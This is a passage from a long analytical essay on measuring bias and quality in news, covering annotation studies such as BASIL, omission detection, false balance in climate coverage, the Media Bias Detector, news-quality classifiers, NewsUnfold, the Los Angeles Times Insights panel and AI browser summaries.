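Informational bias makes up 72 per cent of the total. It appears evenly throughout the articles, while lexical bias is concentrated in the first quarter, perhaps because outlets use strong language to draw readers in. One Fox News report describes Paul Ryan facing "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions".

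Quotations contain 49 per cent of the informational bias and about 24 per cent of the lexical bias. A scoring rule that treats all quotations as objective, like the one in the CheckThat! guidelines, would therefore miss much of the informational bias.

In reports on Donald Trump's declaration of a national emergency over the border wall, the annotators marked three plainly worded passages as negative towards him. The Huffington Post passage did not mention Trump and said that many of the people crossing the border since 2014 were Central American children and families seeking protection such as asylum. Fox News mentioned that Trump had criticised Barack Obama for using executive action. The New York Times reported that Trump had again suggested he should win the Nobel Peace Prize.

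The Fox News detail also shows that an outlet's choice of facts does not always follow its politics. *Crossing the Aisle* (2023) studies how outlets combine impartial coverage with promoting their own side, using both partisan events and "counter-partisan" ones like this.

The Fox News detail may not be a fault, since a voter might want to know that a president is doing what he once criticised. When the annotators disagreed about such details, they checked the other two articles and tended to accept a detail as relevant if another outlet also had it. This is sensible, but it makes a fact that only one reporter found more likely to count as bias.

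The split between the two kinds of bias is also approximate, because the annotators often marked different passages. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, pairs of annotators scored 0.27 to 0.37 for informational bias and 0.12 to 0.15 for lexical bias, even when any overlap between passages counted as a match. Each annotator's markings matched the final labels much more closely than they matched another annotator's, but the annotators had written those labels together.

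BASIL's annotators could see the whole article and the other two reports of the same event. According to *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024), only one other collection, with 46 articles, has sentence labels that take the article's context into account. Even so, BASIL's labels apply only to text that is present, so an annotator could mark the fall in takings in paper A but not the missing injury figures.

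### Omitted facts

A model can be used to infer what a single article leaves out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) did this for 500 English and 500 Chinese articles and sorted the results into eight types. A "comparative omission", for example, leaves out figures that would put a statistic in proportion. If takings in the rest of the town fell by 9 per cent, the fall of 8 per cent on Bridge Street is no evidence against the closure. The eight types are a useful checklist for an editor, but they are weaker evidence of what reporters leave out, because they summarise a model's inferences.

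Headlines are easier to check for omissions because the article contains the facts that the headline left out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) uses full articles to test whether news previews mislead by omission. The method cannot detect a fact that is also missing from the article.

### False statements in factual form

A false sentence can pass as objective, as the invented report of the library vote did. *SciLens* (Smeros, Castillo and Aberer, 2019) gives an example from health news. A website called "Kill or Cure?" reviewed over 1,200 Daily Mail stories and found headlines linking 140 things to causing cancer and 113 to preventing it. Fifty-six, including rice, were on both lists. "Rice causes cancer" and "Rice prevents cancer" would get the same objectivity score, although they contradict each other.

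Quotation makes the problem harder, because a reporter can accurately quote a false claim. *All Things Considered* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares two reports on President Biden's call for gun laws after a school shooting in Texas. Both the Washington Post and the New York Post quoted Biden as saying that people couldn't buy a cannon when the Second Amendment was passed. The New York Post added that fact-checkers had repeatedly declared this false.

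A program that treats "false" as a judging word would give the New York Post's version the worse score, even though it contains more information. Liu and colleagues class the fact-check as content that favours the right. That label fairly describes its political effect, but using such labels to measure quality would penalise a correction.

### Equal treatment of unequal claims

False balance means giving claims roughly equal weight when the evidence for one is much stronger. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that the norm of balanced reporting had helped to separate public discussion of global warming from the science. Other researchers still cite the study as evidence of a current problem.

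Newer figures are much better. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, took a random sample of articles from 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries, published from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change:

- 2,397 (90 per cent) reflected the scientific consensus that humans are the main cause.
- 150 (6 per cent) were falsely balanced.
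- 113 (4 per cent) denied climate change or played down the human role.
- Two attributed it to humans alone.

The share of falsely balanced articles ranged from 10 per cent in 2011 to 1 per cent in 2015. Some newspapers did much worse than average. In Canada's National Post, only 71 per cent of the articles reflected the consensus. The study covers only the causes of climate change, so it does not show whether newspapers treat arguments about climate policy fairly.

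The coders reached an alpha of 0.81, about twice the 0.40 that BABE's trained raters reached for slanted sentences. Regular meetings to refine the rules probably helped, but the coders also had an outside standard, the scientific consensus, to compare each article against. A program that rates wording has no such standard, so it would give a high neutrality score to an article that quotes one climate scientist and one denier without comment, and might give a lower score to one that explains why the denier is wrong.

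False balance can mislead readers even when they know how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a full count of expert opinions, such as how many economists agreed or disagreed with a statement. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse than those who saw only the count at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

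Stating the expert consensus can still help. Northwestern University (2022) describes a study by Megan Imundo and David Rapp in which emphasising the expert consensus on climate change reduced the weight participants gave to deniers. The two findings are compatible because stating the consensus can reduce the distortion without removing it.

Falsely balanced reports can mislead even careful readers. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that such a report may be the only evidence a lay reader has, so it can be rational to draw a false conclusion from it. False balance also occurs outside climate news. According to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, coverage in September 2025 presented the US president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid sides.

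### The case against scoring neutral wording

Given these limits, one could object that neutral wording is worthless as a measure of news quality. Most of the slant in BASIL comes from the choice of facts, false statements can sound neutral, and false balance can earn a high score. A skilled propagandist could therefore write articles that score perfectly.

The objection is right about high scores but overstated. BASIL's annotators found 478 passages with slanted wording in 300 articles, many of them near the top of the article, where hurried readers will see them. Reporters can usually correct these passages without removing any facts, and a program can look for them without information from outside the article.

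Slanted wording might also be a sign of slanted selection, as Westerståhl's defence of proxies implies. Dividing BASIL's counts by the number of words in each outlet's articles gives a rough test:

| Marked passages per 1,000 words | Lexical bias | Informational bias |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Fox News | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Huffington Post | 2.5 | 5.8 |

The New York Times has the lowest rate of both kinds of bias, but the order of the other two outlets depends on which kind is measured. Three outlets are too few to establish whether the two kinds go together.

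Chen and colleagues correctly classified 39 of 60 articles as biased or neutral using only the number of sentences that annotators had marked for lexical bias. Using only the number marked for informational bias, they classified 34 correctly. The difference is too small to show that wording is the better clue, but the result does not support calling wording worthless. Wording may have done well partly because the annotators noticed charged words more readily than a slanted choice of facts when they judged whole articles.

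A low score for neutral wording gives an editor something specific to check. Judging whether an article is true and complete takes outside information, even when the article scores high.

### Grouping reports by event

Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, turn the side-by-side comparison into a program. It groups articles about the same event and splits them into sentences. A classifier then rates the importance of each sentence, using another outlet's report as context. Finally, the program looks for important sentences that have no counterpart in a given article:

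missing facts = important facts in all the reports − facts in this report

Suppose the important facts about Bridge Street are the closure, the takings, the injuries, and the numbers of shops that opened and shut. Paper A leaves out the injuries and the openings, and paper B leaves out the takings and the shops that shut. Each paper is counted as having two omissions, although the omissions favour opposite sides. The program cannot find the 9 per cent fall in the rest of the town, because neither paper reported it. Rosengren's objection to the Swedish studies applies here too.

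Adding 100 words from a Reuters report on the event raised a BERT model's macro-F1 for importance ratings from 0.62 to 0.87, and a larger model with more context reached 0.89. These scores are probably higher than they would be on all sentences, because Jaradat and colleagues discarded examples on which fewer than 75 per cent of annotators agreed.

They then ran the whole program on 2,453 other events. The average number of missing facts per outlet correlated at only 0.28 and 0.32 with two published ratings of outlet bias, and either result could be due to chance. The ratings also cover other kinds of bias, so a strong correlation was unlikely. The count is also not adjusted for length, so a short report will tend to look worse than a long one.

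The program needs several reports on the same event and a reliable way to match their facts. If a third paper wrote that injuries had fallen "by almost two-thirds", the program might fail to match this with the drop from 14 to five and wrongly report that fact as missing. It could also mistake copied articles for independent accounts. In an example from Jaradat and colleagues, Reuters and the right-leaning NewsMax published identical reports. *What's in the News?* (2025) proposes tracing copied and paraphrased passages to their source, but it describes an untested concept.

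Comparing articles also helps a program identify political lean. On 50 hand-labelled articles, a model built by Liu and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.46 when given one article at a time and 0.84 when given both articles on a story. Part of the gain may come from the test's design, since every pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning article and the model only had to identify which was which. Identifying the events that favoured one side was much harder, and the best model had an F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for random guesses. An editor could therefore learn an article's lean without getting reliable evidence for it.

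A simpler way to compare outlets is to count whom they mention and in what tone. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) used language models to do this for 8,358 Albanian articles, without adapting the models to Albanian. Such counts can show that one outlet ignores a politician whom others cover, but they miss differences in the facts reported when two newspapers mention the mayor equally often and in the same tone.

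Grouping articles by event, as the Media Bias Detector also does, is therefore a good way to find facts that some outlets reported and others left out. A person still has to decide whether an omission matters.

### Checking claims

Fact-checking compares a statement with a record outside the news. Smeros and colleagues describe sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes, where people check claims by hand, and an automated method that tests doubtful claims against Wikipedia. These approaches suit claims that politicians repeat or that reference works cover. Checking the injury figures for Bridge Street would require police or hospital records, which may not be public.

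Even a perfect fact-checker would approve both Bridge Street reports, because every statement in them is true. *NewsLens* (Bose, 2026) tries to check for omissions as well by giving a language model five roles: verifying facts, reading the article from a progressive viewpoint, reading it from a conservative one, looking for propaganda and writing a neutral summary. Bose tested the system on only 15 articles, far too few to establish how often it is wrong. The same small model played all five roles, so a gap in its knowledge could affect all of them.

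### Counting sources and quotations

SciLens, built by Smeros and colleagues, scores science news partly by its sources. It checks whether quotations have a named source, follows links to scientific papers and measures how closely the article matches them. It also classifies social media replies by whether they support or question the article. Non-experts judged articles more accurately when they saw these indicators. The fully automatic scores were closer to experts' ratings than unaided non-experts' ratings were.

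This is good evidence that outside information helps, but Smeros and colleagues tested the system on health and nutrition news, where the original research is often online. A report on a council meeting may have no such source to link to.

Counting named sources also does not measure whether they deserve equal weight. An article that quotes one named climate scientist and one named denier would score well. A better score would compare each side's share of the quotations with its share of expert opinion. The denier gets half the quotations, although about 97 per cent of the relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change. That comparison requires a survey of experts, and probably nobody has done one for a dispute like the one over Bridge Street.

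## Scoring systems in use: news collections, readers and editors

Since January 2024, the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector has used language models to label the most prominent stories on major American news sites. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *The Media Bias Detector* and release labels for more than 140,000 articles from 2024. The articles come from ten outlets, ranging from HuffPost and the Guardian to Fox News and Breitbart. The project added 11 more outlets in May 2025, and anyone can compare the outlets' coverage on its website.

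### From homepages to labels

A program takes a snapshot of each homepage five times a day and ranks the stories by position, headline size and pictures. A language model, usually GPT-4o, then labels the top 20. The collection therefore leaves out most of the stories that editors gave less prominence.

| What the model labels | Label | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Topic | 33 topics with 162 subtopics |
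| Article | Type | news report, news analysis, opinion |
| Article and headline | Political lean | −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican) |
| Article and headline | Tone | −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive) |
| Sentence | Type | fact, opinion, borderline, quote, other |
| Sentence | Tone | positive, negative, neutral |
| Sentence | Party mentioned | Democrat, Republican, both, neither |

The model writes a short analysis before it gives a number for lean or tone. A sentence counts as "fact" if it has the form of a factual claim, whether or not it is true. Quotations have their own category, so researchers can exclude them when counting opinions or examine them separately. The program also deletes mentions of the publisher that are not part of the story, according to the Media Bias Detector's *Methodology*. This is a sensible precaution because outlet names shifted the labels of all six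 models that Park and Kim tested.

Haider and colleagues measure lean and tone, and compare outlets with one another or with their own past coverage. They deliberately do not publish a bias score, because calling an article biased requires knowing what an unbiased article would have said. People who disagree about immigration will usually disagree about that too, but they may still agree that the article favours one party. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for the website's design in *Media Bias Detector*.

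Haider and colleagues acknowledge that, with this approach, the labels cannot reveal false balance in a single article. A neutral average also doesn't show that an outlet's journalism is good. The Wall Street Journal scored as the most neutral of the ten outlets, probably because it publishes so much business news, which is less partisan than political news. Haider and colleagues warn that the result holds only for this group of outlets, much as Rosengren warned about comparing Swedish broadcasters only with other media.

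The lean label also depends partly on an article's subject. The project's definition covers articles that match one party's "concerns", and GPT tends to label stories about reproductive rights as Democratic even if they mention neither party and advocate nothing. Suppose an outlet publishes ten plain reports on abortion rulings, each scored −2, and ten on road repairs, each scored 0, so its average lean is −1. If it publishes 20 abortion reports instead of ten, the average moves to −1.33, even though the reports are just as plain. Comparing outlets on one topic at a time, which the website allows, removes much of this problem.

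### What agreement with three raters shows

To test the labels, Haider and colleagues had three PhD students in communication rate 50 articles. A separate group labelled all 1,011 sentences in 25 of those articles. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of people, and between the model and each person. The figures for lean and tone are correlations, and the rest are kappa values.

| Label | Texts | Between people | Between model and people |
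|---|---|---|---|
| Article lean | 50 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Article tone | 50 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Article type | 50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentence type | 1,011 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Sentence tone | 1,011 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Party mentioned | 1,011 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The model agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with one another, so it could replace one of them without much change in the results. This agreement is evidence that the ratings are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are valid. If all the raters mistakenly treat a calm report on abortion as Democratic, a model that makes the same mistake will still match them.

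The model's scores are also consistent across repeated runs. When Haider and colleagues ran the same prompts five times on 50 articles, the lean score was identical every time for 35 articles and the tone score for 37. This rules out large random variation but not a consistent bias in one direction.

The figures for lean and tone are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary day's news. The 50 articles were spread evenly across the scale, from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican and from very negative to very positive, and extreme articles are easier to tell apart. A simple model shows how much this can matter:

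correlation between two raters = variance of the true scores / (variance of the true scores + variance of the errors)

If the true scores in the test have a variance of 10 and the errors have a variance of 2.5, the correlation is 10/12.5, or 0.80. If everyday articles vary less, with a variance of 4, the same errors give a correlation of 4/6.5, or 0.62. The raters and the model would be no worse at the task, but their scores would be less useful for ranking individual articles. Averages over thousands of articles would be affected much less.

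### Headlines, tone and the election

Haider and colleagues found that headlines lean more Republican on average than the articles below them. In politics, which makes up more than half of the collection, the articles lean slightly Democratic and the headlines are close to neutral. They suggest that editors' choices may explain the difference. They doubt that the length or style of headlines is the cause, because headlines and articles have the same average tone.

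The tone results for individual topics weaken that argument. Headlines about sports, culture and health are less positive than their articles, while headlines about politics and disasters are as negative as their articles or slightly less so. For most of these topics, headlines score closer to zero than articles, as one would expect if a headline contains too few words to justify a strong score. The differences cancel out in the overall average because some topics are positive and others negative.

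The same effect would move political headlines from slightly Democratic to neutral, so that part of the finding may have little to do with editors. Business and economic news is stronger evidence of editors' influence. Its articles are fairly neutral, but their headlines often lean Republican, which a shift towards zero cannot produce. Scoring each article's first sentence, which is about as short as a headline, would help separate the two explanations.

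Most of the news in the collection has a negative tone, especially news about politics. The prompt doesn't define an article's "overall tone", so a calm report of a massacre and a gloomy report on a budget could get the same score. Haider and colleagues accept that the label combines the choice of events with the choice of words. The finding therefore describes what readers encounter but doesn't show that reporters write gloomily.

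The project's firmest result is a count of articles by topic, which does not depend on judging their wording. In 2024, the ten outlets published more than four times as many articles on the election as a contest (polls and campaign strategy, for example) as on all policy topics combined. The topic labels are reasonably reliable, with a kappa of 0.65 between model and people. The count is evidence about Westerståhl's criterion of relevance, which a score for neutral wording does not measure, but it cannot show how much policy coverage there should have been.

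### A quality classifier that does not match the ratings

Magdalena Wojcieszak, a communication researcher, presented a more ambitious system at a conference in Cape Town in June 2026. Bruns (2026) reports in *A New Classifier for News Content Quality* that it scores individual articles for clarity, depth, sourcing, engaging writing, clickbait, importance, personal framing and one-sidedness. Wojcieszak's team tested it on about 1,400 hand-labelled excerpts, then applied it to about 194,000 articles from 28 English-language outlets.

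They used factor analysis, a method that groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, and found three dimensions:

- **Rigour:** clear writing, depth, good sourcing and no clickbait.
- **Seriousness:** an important subject, little personal content and less engaging writing.
- **Impartiality:** no one-sidedness and no ideological slant.

Impartiality, the closest of these to neutral wording, forms a separate group from sourcing and depth. This suggests that an impartial article is not necessarily well researched, so neutrality may be a poor proxy for quality. However, some forms of factor analysis force the dimensions to be unrelated, so the direct correlation between impartiality and sourcing would be better evidence.

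Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, give details of what appears to be the same classifier. Wojcieszak is one of the authors. Two people first labelled 1,000 articles, with an alpha of about 0.71 for engaging writing and 0.75 to 0.95 for the other qualities. A model trained on these labels did not do well enough, so the team used it to find articles likely to have rare scores, and one person labelled another 450. The final version reached these results:

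| Quality | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear writing | 80% | 0.79 |
| Engaging writing | 75% | 0.58 |
| Personal tone | 71% | 0.69 |
| Clickbait | 86% | 0.66 |

In a later check on 25 articles and 75 summaries of them, accuracy for clickbait rose to 99 per cent, with one error in 100 texts, but macro-F1 was only 0.50. Together, these figures mean that the classifier did not correctly identify any clickbait, because there was hardly any to find. The 99 per cent accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that it can detect clickbait.

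According to Bruns, the classifier's results do not correlate directly with existing media ratings, and this is "partly the point", since those ratings have faults of their own. They rate whole outlets, and some mix quality with political bias.

Data from Xia and colleagues support the second complaint. Their paper lists a political bias rating and an expert quality score for 14 American outlets, and the correlation between quality and distance from the political centre is −0.89. Reuters, 0.5 points from the centre, has the top quality score of 1.00, while Fox News, 8 points from the centre, has 0.53. The correlation could arise because partisan outlets are less accurate or because the experts marked them down for being partisan. Also, 14 outlets chosen to span the political spectrum cannot represent all news.

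Ad Fontes Media's rating guide, *Vertical Rating Rubric 2024 v1* (2023), puts fabricated information, selective stories, insults and opinion on one scale. A program that detects only opinions and insults would therefore partly match these ratings, even if it could not recognise false statements. Any study that finds subjective articles less "reliable" needs to check whether subjectivity was part of the reliability rating.

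Agreement among the raters does not remove this difficulty. McElroy and colleagues took their quality scores from an earlier study, which found that six sets of expert ratings largely agreed on which websites were better, and combined the six into one score. The experts may agree because they are right or because they use similar criteria, as with the tools that predict reoffending from arrest records.

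The lack of correlation does not discredit either the expert ratings or the classifier. The ratings take account of false statements, which a classifier that sees only the text cannot check, and the classifier can distinguish a good article from a bad one at the same outlet. But a high correlation would have counted as support for the classifier, so a low one should count as at least mild evidence against it. A fairer test would average the classifier's scores for each outlet and compare how well those averages and the expert ratings predict an independent measure, such as how often the outlet fails independent fact-checks.

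Scores can closely match outside measures of the same thing. The Media Bias Detector's average lean for each outlet accounts for 95 and 98 per cent of the variation in two earlier sets of slant estimates, one based on what Facebook users shared and the other on crowdsourced ratings of articles. The comparison covers only ten outlets, spread widely across the political scale, so a close match was easier to achieve than it would be among ten centrist papers. The match is still good evidence that the average lean separates left from right.

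"Quality" can also mean popularity. In *How to Write High-quality News on Social Network?*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2019) studied about 307,000 posts by four large Chinese news accounts on the social network Weibo. They measured quality by the number of likes, comments and reposts. Posts with a more emotional style scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.23 within each account, and the correlation for exclamation marks was 0.31. The study shows that emotional posts were more popular, but it offers no evidence that their reporting was better. Wojcieszak's classifier counts engaging writing against seriousness, so a news desk could get opposite advice from using the two systems.

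### A subjectivity gauge for fact-checkers

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows its scores to users, whereas most readers never see the scores in a research collection. The tool, called the Verification Assistant, is part of a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users, built mainly for journalists and fact-checkers. A user submits the address of an article, and the tool highlights sentences it classifies as subjective. A gauge shows a percentage for the whole text and one of three labels: "objective", "somewhat subjective" or "highly subjective".

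The classifier behind the gauge was trained on the 2023 CheckThat! data. Its F1 was 0.87 in Turkish, 0.78 in English and 0.74 in German. The extension's menus are available in ten languages, including Arabic and Japanese, but the classifier may not be reliable in all of them, since results in the 2025 competition varied widely between languages.

The gauge appears beside other signals of very different quality. The detector of 23 persuasion techniques has an average macro-F1 of 0.24 over nine languages, and the classifier that separates objective reporting from opinion and satire has 0.49. A user who sees the three displays side by side may give them equal weight. After users asked for help, Milner and colleagues added pop-up explanations of what each classifier measures. These are useful, but an error rate beside each result would help more.

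They surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who rated their satisfaction with the assistant 3.56 out of 5 on average. The rating covers the whole tool, so it doesn't show whether the gauge helped anyone. In separate sessions, journalists and fact-checkers used the assistant on real content and discussed how it affected their judgement, but the aim was to improve the design. The team could test whether the gauge improves judgement by giving half the participants a version without it and comparing the two groups' mistakes.

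The most common fault was failure to extract the page, which happened in about 31 per cent of requests in 2025, sometimes because the user had entered a wrong address. News sites also change their layouts and restrict access. A researcher who used such a tool to compare publishers would miss many articles, and probably more from some publishers than from others.

### Yellow sentences and readers' feedback

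NewsUnfold, a news-reading website, colours sentences yellow if a classifier trained on BABE labels them biased and grey if it does not. Readers can agree or disagree with each label. Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues (2024) hoped the labels and feedback would make people read more critically and provide cheap training data.

The researchers first ran a paid online study of 240 people and kept 206 for the analysis. One group saw all the program's labels, another saw them on alternate sentences, and a control group saw none. All three groups matched expert labels about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.58, so seeing the program's labels evidently did not bring people's judgements closer to the experts'.

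The website then ran for a week in March 2023 with 12 articles. Of its 187 visitors, 158 read an article and 33 gave feedback, leaving 1,997 responses. After removing two suspected spammers, the team had majority labels for 310 sentences. The alpha was 0.50, compared with 0.40 for BABE. Hinterreiter and colleagues conclude that readers can be a reliable alternative to expensive experts.

There is another possible reason for the higher agreement. All the readers saw the same coloured label before answering, and people who simply accept a label will agree with each other. Suppose the program marks half the sentences as biased, and every reader accepts its verdict 85.5 per cent of the time without thinking about the sentence. Two readers then agree on 0.855² + 0.145² = 0.75 of the sentences, and chance alone would give 0.50:

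alpha = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

That equals the reported figure, even though nobody in the example judged anything. The paid study suggests that the real effect was smaller, because alpha was 0.23 for people who saw every label and 0.20 for those who saw none. But the website had no control group, and its volunteers read different articles. Hiding the labels from a random half of the visitors would show how large the effect is on the website.

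The readers' labels matched expert judgements on 282 of the 310 sentences. Most of the disagreements involved quotations, with the labels differing on 17 of the 69 sentences made up mainly of direct quotes and 11 of the other 241. Some users also complained about highlighted quotations. Wessel and Horych found the same fault in their template sentences, and here it appears in articles that people were reading. The team suggests giving quotations a different colour or leaving them unmarked.

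Adding the new sentences to BABE raised the classifier's F1 from 0.80 to 0.82. This small gain is uncertain because the test data also included new sentences, and the people who labeled them had seen an earlier classifier's output.

### Whether labels change readers' minds

Almost all of the 13 NewsUnfold users who filled in a survey said the highlights made them read more critically, though people often say this about a tool they have just volunteered to try. Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 experts and surveyed 150 news consumers about the Media Bias Detector. The consumers found it useful and generally trusted AI tools more than the experts did. Neither trust nor perceived usefulness shows that people judge the news more accurately.

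In two experiments published in 2025, Spinde and other researchers showed people labelled examples of biased news, then tested how accurately they could find bias in unlabelled news on new topics. Labels on whole sentences improved accuracy, whether people or an AI system had made them. The gain over the control group was 0.42 standard deviations with human labels and 0.23 with AI labels. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average person did better than about 66 per cent of the control group after seeing human labels, and better than about 59 per cent after seeing AI labels.

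The benefit was modest but real, and it carried over to text without labels. Labelling phrases with a political side, however, made people less accurate. "Accurate" here means agreeing with the researchers' own labels, so the participants may partly have learned one group's idea of bias.

The hostile media effect is a further obstacle for labels because it influences ordinary readers as well as raters. Hinterreiter and colleagues cite research in which people often saw content matching their beliefs as neutral and content challenging them as biased. A reader who thinks a balanced report is hostile may take a "neutral" label as proof that the software is biased too. Feroz and Kunst's experiment suggests a related limit, since softer wording in headlines barely changed how biased Republicans found them.

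### The Los Angeles Times and automatic opposing views

In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times added an AI-generated panel called Insights to some of its opinion and commentary pieces. The panel placed each piece on a political scale from left to right, summarised its argument and listed opposing views. The paper's journalists did not review the panel's text before it appeared.

The panel caused trouble almost immediately. On a column about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California, it included a statement that some local accounts had presented the 1920s Klan as a response to social change rather than a movement driven by hate. The paper removed the panel from that column.

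The problem was the panel's design, not the left-to-right label. The panel was meant to supply other views on whatever the columnist had argued, but some arguments have no respectable opposing view. A system that always looks for one will sometimes add false balance to an article that had none. Since the panel appeared under the newspaper's name, readers could reasonably take its text as the paper's own. Allowing the software to leave the panel empty and having an editor check the text before publication would have reduced the risk.

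### AI summaries that soften the news

Some web browsers now have AI assistants that summarize news articles. Xia and colleagues collected summaries of 13,777 political articles from the assistants in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. They scored the articles and the summaries with the same tools, mainly GPT-5.2 for political slant, anger and fear.

| Share of texts | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
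|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ideological slant | 61% | 75% | 68% | 63% |
| No anger | 40% | 80% | 67% | 59% |
| No fear | 22% | 35% | 28% | 28% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the summaries consistently reduce political bias. The size of the change depends heavily on the browser. Edge raised the share of neutral texts by 14 percentage points, but Comet raised it by only two, because it also produced slanted summaries of neutral articles, which offset many of its neutral summaries of slanted ones.

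The three browsers also softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. On average, 41 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary, compared with 23 per cent of unfavourable ones. Xia and colleagues read a sample and suggest that the articles may express praise and criticism differently, so the gap is not clear evidence of a political preference in the software.

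Anger drops much more, but it is hard to say whether this is an improvement. The prompt covers all the anger expressed in a report and does not separate the writer's from that of the people quoted. A summary that leaves out a flood victim's angry words about the council will therefore look calmer, even if the reporter wrote nothing angry. Summaries are also short, which leaves less room for strong feelings.

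The researchers checked accuracy separately. On average, the original article fully supported 83 per cent of the sentences in a summary, contradicted 2.5 per cent and neither confirmed nor contradicted the rest. Most errors were minor, such as loose wording or added background. Edge's summaries were the most accurate and also reduced anger and fear the most. But Chrome's summaries were less often angry than Comet's and also less accurate (77 per cent against 83), so there was no consistent link between calmness and accuracy across the three browsers.

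This measure counts only what a summary contains. If an article reports a fall in shop takings and a fall in road injuries, a summary that mentions only the takings can score 100 per cent for accuracy and do well on neutrality. The summary would reduce a balanced report to something like paper A's account of Bridge Street. An audit of AI summaries should therefore also count the important facts they leave out.

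### When a score governs ranking, advertising or editing

The browser study gives direct evidence that software already changes the tone of news before people read it. Yang and colleagues' system instead gives writers advice based on its scores. Because it measures quality by popularity, news writers who followed its advice would use more exclamation marks and emotional words. Yang and colleagues found that posts with these features were more popular on Weibo, but they did not show that changing a post's style would make it more popular, and they did not track any newsroom that took the advice.

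Verhoeven and colleagues found that a misinformation classifier did worse on publishers that appeared less often in its training data. A search engine that ranked news with a similar classifier would probably misjudge small local outlets more often than national ones, though this is an inference, since the researchers didn't test a search engine.

Most other claims about what such scores would do to publishers are conjecture, because the studies described here did not observe publishers before and after a score began to affect their income. But one of the reporters Tuchman studied hid opinions in quotation marks, and a ranking system that ignores quoted text would give reporters a new reason to do the same.

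*Could Quoting Data Patterns Help in Identifying Journalistic Behavior Online?* considers whether patterns of quotation, such as the share of experts among the people quoted, could help platforms recognise real journalism. It also warns that disinformation groups exploit the unclear distinction between news and other online content. Such patterns may work well as long as nobody tries to imitate them, but once they affect ranking, a fake news site could easily quote a few invented experts.

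Advertising could affect which subjects get covered. Suppose an advertiser avoids articles that a program labels as angry, and a newspaper publishes 200 articles a month, 20 of them about a war. The program flags 60 per cent of the war reports and 5 per cent of the others. The paper loses advertising on 12 war reports and nine other articles, so covering the war becomes much less profitable per article. An editor short of money might cut back that coverage, and the newspaper's average anger score would then improve without anyone writing more carefully.

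Readers can also manipulate feedback systems. NewsUnfold labeled a sentence by majority vote once it had at least five votes, so three coordinated readers could decide some labels. Hinterreiter and colleagues acknowledge that a political group could try to shift the classifier this way, and that the altered highlights could then influence later readers. They screened for spammers, but the screening might miss such a group if its members behaved like ordinary users who agree.

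A score carries the least risk when only the writer and editor see it before publication, because they know which words are quotations and can ignore a bad suggestion. The risk grows if a manager sets a target for the score, since writers may find it quickest to meet the target by deleting an accurate but unpleasant quotation. A newsroom could check for this by introducing the tool on some desks before others, then comparing their scores, corrections, omitted facts and the range of people they quote.
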